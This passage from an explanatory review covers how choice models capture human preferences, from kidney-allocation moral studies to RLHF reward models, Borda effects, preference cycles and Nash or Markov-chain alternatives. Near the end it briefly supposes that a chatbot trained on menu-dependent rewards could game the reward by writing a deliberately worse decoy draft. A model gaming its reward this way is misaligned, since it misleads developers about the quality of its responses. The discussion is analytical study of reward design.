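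"Principle" here means a pattern in the answers of a large group. The researchers did not ask participants whether they accept that criminals have a weaker claim than other people to be saved before a dog. Some might reject the idea if they read it, and the hybrid model at least puts it in a form they could inspect.

### Repeated questions about kidney patients

Kidney transplants pose a similar problem in real life, because there are more patients than donated kidneys. In an early study described by Noothigattu and colleagues, 289 online workers compared eight types of patient. The researchers turned the answers into weights that could break ties between plans that give kidneys to the same number of people. If 90% of people choose a young patient over an old one, the young patient's weight is nine times as large. Noothigattu and colleagues object that this preference does not mean a transplant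 for the young patient is nine times as valuable to society.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people give the same answers on different days. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up repeatedly, with the patients and features in varying order. The main study recruited 82 people and analysed the 52 who answered at least half of the questions. One of its controversial pairs was:

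| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly working hours afterwards | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | normal | overweight |
| Share of choices | 63% | 37% |

For each repeated pair, the researchers measured stability as how often participants made their own more frequent choice. It was at least 99% on three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% on three controversial ones. Someone who made 20 choices by coin toss would score about 59%. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. In a smaller study of 19 people with simpler patient descriptions, stability on the most controversial pair was 90%.

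Close calls seem to explain the inconsistency better than haste does, because participants took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a logit to each participant's answers, with a weight for each difference between the patients. On controversial pairs, participants' answers were more stable the further apart this model scored the two patients (a correlation of 0.43). Part of this link may be automatic, since the scores were fitted to the same answers, and wavering on a pair brings the two patients' scores closer together.

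The researchers also trained a separate model on each session. Two models of the same participant predicted the same choice for 80% of all possible pairs. The figure was 89% for an artificial participant who always followed one rule, because 60 answers are too few to reveal the rule exactly. Boerstler and colleagues take the difference between these figures as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session. But the artificial participant made no random errors, and a person with fixed weights who made some would also have scored below 89%.

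A person with stable values can still waver between two patients whose claims are nearly equal. This is a problem for anyone building a model, because close calls show most clearly how a person trades one feature against another. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes asking people repeatedly over time, so that the answers are more likely to reflect deeply held views. This would help filter out passing moods, but it may not remove prejudices, which can be as stable as considered judgements.

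### What participants said about their reasons

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the American public. Participants imagined advising a hospital committee, said which facts about patients should count, and explained which patient they chose from each of three pairs.

Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot represent. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, and others counted only young children. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight, and one worried that AI systems "don't think like a human".

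The interviews may have shaped some of these rules. The researchers told participants that patients live an average of five to ten years on dialysis, and several participants then treated a wait of five years as a threshold.

Almost all participants said without prompting that gender should not count, but people in the Moral Machine data tended to save women over men. The two studies involved different people and different situations, so they don't prove that anyone contradicted themselves. They suggest, though, that a forced choice can produce a weight for a feature that many people would refuse to consider if asked.

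### Models that follow people's heuristics

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, try to learn such rules from choices. Their September 2025 paper describes a model with two stages. It first converts each feature of each patient into a score, using a separate curve h for every feature, and then compares the totals:

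P(A over B) = σ( Σ [hᵢ(aᵢ) − hᵢ(bᵢ)] ), where the sum runs over all features i and σ is an S-shaped function.

If the curve for dependents gives 0 to a patient with none and 1 to everyone else, it represents the threshold that some participants described. The formula follows from four axioms, along with a continuity condition:

- The order in which the patients appear makes no difference.
- The probabilities for A against B and for B against C determine the probability for A against C.
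- For any patient and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some possible rival would give exactly that probability.
- The effect of changing two features together can be calculated from the effects of changing each one alone.

The first three axioms imply that leads add up across comparisons, as log odds do in the logit model, so each patient has one fixed score. The fourth axiom splits each score into one part per feature. A weaker version of it lets one feature change the curves of the others.

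These axioms exclude one of the heuristics from the interviews, which was to disregard small differences between patients. At least seven participants seemed to use it. Suppose someone ignores any gap in waiting time below three years. She treats waits of one and three years as equal, and three and five years as equal, but favours five years over one. Fixed scores can't reproduce this, because the two equalities would make one and five years equal too.

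Cousins and colleagues tested the model on participants from the repeated-question studies and on simulated people who followed known heuristics. The table gives average accuracy on choices kept out of training.

| Model | Smaller study (15 people) | Main study (40 people) | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
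| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

For real participants, the new model was at most one point better than logistic regression, far less than the variation in the results. Its advantage is that people can read its curves as rules. For one participant, the curves suggest that having any dependents mattered much more than their number, and that years of life gained counted only for patients without dependents. The model predicted 78% of this person's choices, against 76% for logistic regression. It also recovered the thresholds of a simulated person, whose rules the researchers knew. They have not yet checked with real participants whether the curves describe how those participants decided.

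### The same verdict for different reasons

Even an accurate account of someone's heuristics may leave out why a feature matters to them. The people Keswani and colleagues interviewed gave three reasons for favouring patients who had waited longer. A long wait can indicate an urgent need, it can mean years of suffering on dialysis, or it can simply make it that patient's turn. Two made-up cases separate these reasons:

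| Reason for counting the wait | Ana: waited 7 years, no dialysis, stable. Ben: waited 3 years, on dialysis, getting worse | Cal: waited 7 years, on dialysis, stable. Dee: waited 3 years, on dialysis, getting worse |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Ben | Dee |
| Years on dialysis | Ben | Cal |
| Place in the queue | Ana | Cal |

A model given only the waiting times would pick Ana and Cal for everyone. It could match the choices of all three kinds of people perfectly as long as longer waits went with more dialysis and greater urgency. Adding dialysis and urgency to the data would let it distinguish the three kinds, but the modeller has to know that these facts matter, and here that knowledge came from interviews.

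People's reasons also determine what would change their minds. Some participants counted heavy drinking against patients because those patients might not look after a new kidney, and others because they held patients responsible for their illness. If research showed that former drinkers look after their transplants as well as anyone else, the first group should stop counting it, but the second would have no reason to. A model that gives drinking the same weight for both groups does not represent this difference.

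Matching people's verdicts may be enough when the cases stay similar and little is at stake. Cousins and colleagues accept this for online recommendations, but argue that moral decisions need a model whose reasoning people can examine. Because some heuristics come from fatigue or bias, they suggest letting users replace these with rules they prefer. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which people expected AI systems to justify moral decisions as fully as humans do. A hospital that relied on matching verdicts could tell a patient who was refused a kidney how most people would have chosen, but not their reasons for choosing that way.

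## Reward models trained on choices between AI responses

Chatbot developers also collect choices without the reasons for them. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a network called a reward model learns to give responses scores that predict these picks. The developers then use the scores as a training objective for the chatbot, which learns to write responses that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

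### A logit for pairs and rankings

The standard reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The probability that an annotator prefers y to another response z follows the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y over z) = exp(r(x, y)) / (exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, z))).

This is the multinomial logit for a menu of two. If annotators rank several responses, developers can use the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of logit choices. The annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. If three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a 67% chance of being picked first, and the second then has a 73% chance of being picked over the third. The whole ranking has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or 49%.

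Developers can also split a ranking of four responses into its six pairs and use Bradley-Terry. Theory suggests that this wastes some information, but the practical difference may be small. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compared the two methods on three simulated robot tasks, with a vision-language model ranking three to five images at a time. One of the two had the highest success rate in two of the three tasks. The experiment used no human rankings, and people may find long rankings harder than an AI model does.

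When developers tune the chatbot, they usually penalise it for moving far from its original behaviour. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1 (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*). Suppose the original chatbot gives one response 80% of the time and another 20%, and the second scores 1 point higher. The tuned chatbot gives the second response 65% of the time if β is 0.5, and almost always if β is 0.1.

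Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the same formula so that a response's score is β times the logarithm of the factor by which tuning has multiplied its probability. It then fits these scores to the annotators' choices.

In all these methods, a response's score depends only on the prompt and the response itself, not on the other responses the annotator saw. The odds of choosing one response over another are therefore the same on every menu that contains both, so the models satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

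### Near-duplicates on larger menus

IIA is especially implausible for language, because there are many ways to say the same thing. Xu, Dong and colleagues showed how this can reverse a reward model's scores in *RLHF and IIA* (2023). Suppose 60% of annotators want one kind of response, 40% want another, and nobody cares about the wording. A menu contains two versions of the first kind and one of the second. The 60% split evenly between the two versions, so the three responses get 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices.

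A logit can match these shares only by scoring the minority's response higher, by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29. If annotators instead see one response of each kind, the shares are 60% and 40%, and the majority's response scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The annotators' tastes are the same in both cases, but a chatbot trained to maximise the first scores would always give the response that fewer people want.

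Xu and colleagues also derived when this happens if the chatbot itself writes the menus. Suppose 80% of its responses are the kind the majority prefers. On menus of four that contain both kinds, about 66% of the responses are then the majority's kind, so a logit that scored both kinds equally would predict that annotators choose that kind 66% of the time. If they choose it only 60% of the time, the fitted logit gives it a lower score than the other kind, even though most people prefer it. The majority needed to avoid this error approaches 80% on larger menus, while any majority is enough on pairs. The error is therefore more likely when the chatbot already writes what most people want.

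They tested this with the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate annotators, who chose GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on 800 pairs agreed with the simulated annotators on about 70% of test pairs. A second model, trained on 800 menus with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, agreed on fewer than half. Agreement fell below half because GPT-4 wrote 75% of the answers on these menus but received only 70% of the choices.

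This result came from one prompt with no human annotators, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the flaw is not pronounced in the usual method of training a reward model on pairs. But some other methods failed on pairs too. One of them, inclusive learning, treats the logarithm of a response's probability as its reward, and is meant to give each kind of response as often as people prefer it. In the example above, if each kind of response can be written in ten ways, the chatbot gives the majority's kind 60% of the time, as intended. If the minority's kind can instead be written in 100 ways, that share falls to 13%. Long answers can be worded in more ways than short ones, so this method would tend to favour them.

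### Pairs and the Borda count

A reward model trained on pairs can still depend on the other responses in the data. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that the model ranks responses by their Borda count, which here is a response's average share of votes in comparisons with the other responses.

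If each response has its own score and annotators compare all pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores make each response's predicted average share equal its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual average share.

Suppose a chatbot can give a brief answer, a detailed one or a rambling version of the detailed one. From best to worst, 60% of annotators rank them brief, detailed, rambling, and the other 40% rank them detailed, rambling, brief.

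| Response | Votes against brief | Votes against detailed | Votes against rambling | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The detailed answer scores highest because it beats the rambling one every time. The fitted model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer the detailed answer to the brief one, although only 40% do. Without the rambling answer, the brief one would score highest. This reversal comes from combining people with different tastes, as with pooled click data. It resembles a decoy effect, although no annotator changed their mind. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found the same kind of reversal in a simulation. The tuned policy favoured the majority's choice when there were two responses, and switched almost completely to the other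 when a third was added.

Near-duplicates can also change the average. If we add three close copies of the detailed answer, it splits the votes evenly with each copy, and its average falls to 58%. The brief answer still gets 60% against every other answer, so it now scores highest. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) tested this with descriptions of Paris, using GPT-4o-mini both to write them and to simulate the annotators. Adding near-copies changed which topic had the highest reward.

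The proposed remedy gives less weight to responses that have many close neighbours, so that four versions of one answer count about as much as one. With this weighting, the rewards in the Paris test hardly changed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states that the weighted method is robust if small changes to a response cause only small changes in how often people prefer it. Changing a single word could break this condition by reversing an answer's meaning. The weighting also doesn't fix the original problem with the rambling answer, because that answer isn't a copy of another.

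### A cycle that no score can fit

Some sets of pairwise choices have no good ranking. Suppose one third of annotators rank three responses 1, 2, 3, another third 2, 3, 1, and the rest 3, 1, 2. Then two thirds prefer response 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. Each annotator has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

Dong and colleagues use these proportions to show what a single score cannot fit. To predict a probability of 2/3, the model needs a score difference equal to the log odds, ln 2, or 0.69. Going round the cycle, the three differences would have to add up to 3 ln 2, or 2.08. But the differences between scores cancel:

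(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 0.

The model does best by giving all three responses the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair. Its average negative log-likelihood is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicts the true probabilities, so the excess loss is 0.057.

The excess also depends on what the reward model can tell apart. A typical reward model turns the prompt and response into an embedding and calculates the score from it, so responses with the same embedding must get the same score. Dong and colleagues split the excess loss into two parts:

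- **Embedding loss** comes from responses that people distinguish but the embedding does not.
- **Agreement cost** comes from preferences that remain visible in the embedding but that no single score can fit.

In their example, the three responses have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). An embedding that keeps only the first feature merges responses 1 and 3. Response 2 loses to one of them and beats the other, so it appears to win half the time against the merged pair, which hides the cycle.

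| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The richer embedding removes the first loss but exposes the cycle, and in this case the total loss stays the same. Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds on the two parts that move in opposite directions as an embedding gains detail, and conclude that an embedding of intermediate size can be best.

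They tested this on simulated data and three real datasets. One was Jester, a set of joke ratings that they turned into pairwise preferences. The others were the sushi rankings and MT-Bench, a set of human judgements of chatbot conversations. On all three, larger embeddings had a lower embedding loss and a higher agreement cost. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size. For MT-Bench, the only one of the three that concerns AI responses, Dong and colleagues say only that the total "may be" lowest at an intermediate size.

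The split is exact, but the advice to prefer an intermediate embedding is less well supported. A richer embedding cannot worsen the best possible fit, because the network can ignore the added features and reproduce the old scores. So if the fitting is unrestricted and finds the best scores, the agreement cost cannot rise by more than the embedding loss falls. However, the theory restricts how far apart the scores may be, and the DPO tests averaged the scores of a fixed policy instead of refitting them. These choices, or incomplete fitting, could make an intermediate embedding fit best. With little data, a large embedding might also fit noise, but that problem is separate from cycles.

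Training the embedding and reward together does not guarantee a good balance either. Each round of the procedure that Dong and colleagues analyse shifts the chatbot towards responses with higher scores and then refits the model. The procedure can settle only when all the responses the chatbot still produces have the same score. In a ten-round simulation, the total excess loss rose.

### Hidden groups of annotators

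Suppose 60% of annotators pick response A over B. Several populations could produce this figure:

| Population | Pick A once | Pick A both times if asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% always prefer A and 40% always prefer B | 60% | 60% |
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 60% | 36% |
| 20% always prefer A and the rest see no difference and guess | 60% | 40% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous pairwise choices reveal the overall preference, but not how much of the disagreement is lasting or how many people had no preference and were forced to choose. Researchers can measure lasting disagreement by asking the same annotators again, as the kidney studies did with repeated pairs of patients, and can find the share with no preference by letting people decline to choose. The paper tests these results only on synthetic data built to match the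 theory.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a related limit: when the data doesn't show which annotator made which choice, a large class of methods can't reliably estimate how much people differ in the strength of their preferences. Under the paper's model, two comparisons from each person are enough to estimate this difference, and the two can be on different questions.

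Rankings of three responses also link several comparisons to one person. Suppose half the annotators in one population rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second population, all six rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50/50 in both populations, so anonymous pairwise comparisons can't distinguish them. One full ranking from each annotator would distinguish them, because nobody in the first population ranks B first, while a third of people in the second do.

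Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes similar work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who fit separate policies to the hidden groups. Such rankings are not necessary if developers record who made each choice, since several pairs from the same annotator can serve the same purpose. A single ranking also doesn't show whether the annotator would give the same ranking a week later.

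Better data also help only if the model can use them. When Plackett-Luce is fitted to the first population's rankings, it gives B the highest score because B never comes last, and it predicts that 41% of annotators put B first, although none do. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, similarly warns that models of this kind will probably misjudge preferences on polarising subjects. A mixture model with separate scores for each group could represent both halves of the population, but developers would still have to decide whose scores the chatbot should maximise for a given user.

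### Replacing the single score

Nash learning, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, drops the assumption that each response has one score. A network takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer one to the other. A policy is then trained with the aim that people prefer its responses at least half the time to those of any rival policy. In the cycle of three responses, a chatbot that always gave response 1 would lose to one that always gave response 3. The solution is to give each of the three a third of the time.

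If there is no penalty for departing from the original chatbot, the rambling answer in the earlier example has no effect under this method either. The brief answer beats each of the others with 60% of the votes, so the chatbot always gives it. *Jackpot!* found the same stability in simulation with maximal lotteries, a voting method that follows the same principle. The drawback is that the 40% of people who like the brief answer least never get anything else.

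Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that Nash learning is pessimistic, because it prepares for the worst possible rival. They propose moving repeatedly from one response to another that people tend to prefer. From response x, the chance of moving to y is proportional to

(original probability of y) × exp(U(x, y)),

where U(x, y) measures how strongly people prefer y to x. The policy is the distribution of responses after many moves. In the three-response cycle, with U equal to the log odds and equal original probabilities, a chain at response 1 moves to 3 with probability 57%, stays at 1 with 29% and moves to 2 with 14%. In the long run, it spends a third of its time at each.

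A reward model would give the same result here, since equal scores leave the original probabilities unchanged. The brief, detailed and rambling answers show the difference between the methods more clearly. In the table, the original chatbot gives every available answer equally often, β is 1, and U is the share of annotators who prefer y to x, minus one half. "Strong" means U is multiplied by 5. The percentages follow the order of the column headings.

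| Method | Brief, detailed | Brief, detailed, rambling |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 60%, 40% | 38%, 51%, 11% |
| Nash learning, no penalty | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Nash learning | 52%, 48% | 36%, 37%, 27% |
| Markov chain | 52%, 48% | 36%, 37%, 27% |
| Nash learning, strong | 62%, 38% | 49%, 40%, 11% |
| Markov chain, strong | 62%, 38% | 46%, 39%, 15% |

With the weaker preferences, both alternatives reverse the order of the brief and detailed answers when the rambling one is added, just as the reward model does. A result by Koriyama and Liang explains the similarity. When preferences are close to what a single score can express, the first step of both methods is nearly the same as RLHF, with each response's reward equal to its average advantage over the original chatbot's responses. Later steps, mainly the second, correct for the part of the preferences that a single score cannot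 express.

Dropping the single score therefore preserves information about cycles but does not by itself make the policy independent of which other responses are available. The methods also weigh people's preferences differently: in this example, Nash learning without the penalty follows the majority, while the Borda count gives some weight to the minority's ranking of the brief answer last, which may reflect strong dislike. Pairwise votes don't show whether it does, so they are not enough to determine which method treats the annotators better.

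### Which menu a reward should use

The reward can also depend on the menu A, as it does in FATE-Net and the context-dependent random utility model. Such a reward r(x, y, A) could fit the cycle exactly by scoring response 1 above 2 on the menu {1, 2}, 2 above 3 on {2, 3}, and 3 above 1 on {1, 3}. It could also capture how annotators divide their choices between near-duplicates, or how a poor response makes a similar one look good.

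To train a chatbot, however, a developer must decide which menu to use, because a user normally receives only one response. In the example by Xu and colleagues, a menu-sensitive reward fits the choices perfectly, but the response it scores highest depends on the menu. When the menu is a pair, the majority's response scores highest, with 60% of the choices. When the menu includes two versions of that response, they split the majority's choices, and the minority's response scores highest with 40%. Both predictions are correct, so a more accurate reward would not settle which response the chatbot should give.

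The developer might use the drafts the chatbot has just written as the menu. Training could then change the menu as well as the response. If annotators are susceptible to decoy effects, the chatbot could earn a higher reward for a mediocre draft by also writing a worse version of it. Under a softmax, the developer also could not compare the scores of drafts from different menus.

Fixing the set of comparison responses would prevent this manipulation, but each new response would again have a single score, so the chatbot's objective could no longer express a cycle. Which answer scores higher also depends on the set. If the set contains only the detailed answer, the brief one wins 60% of the votes and is the better choice. If it is an equal mixture of all three answers, and an answer's comparison with itself counts as a tie, the brief answer gets 57% and the detailed one gets 63%. The developer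 has to justify the mixture on other grounds, for instance that it matches the answers users would otherwise receive.
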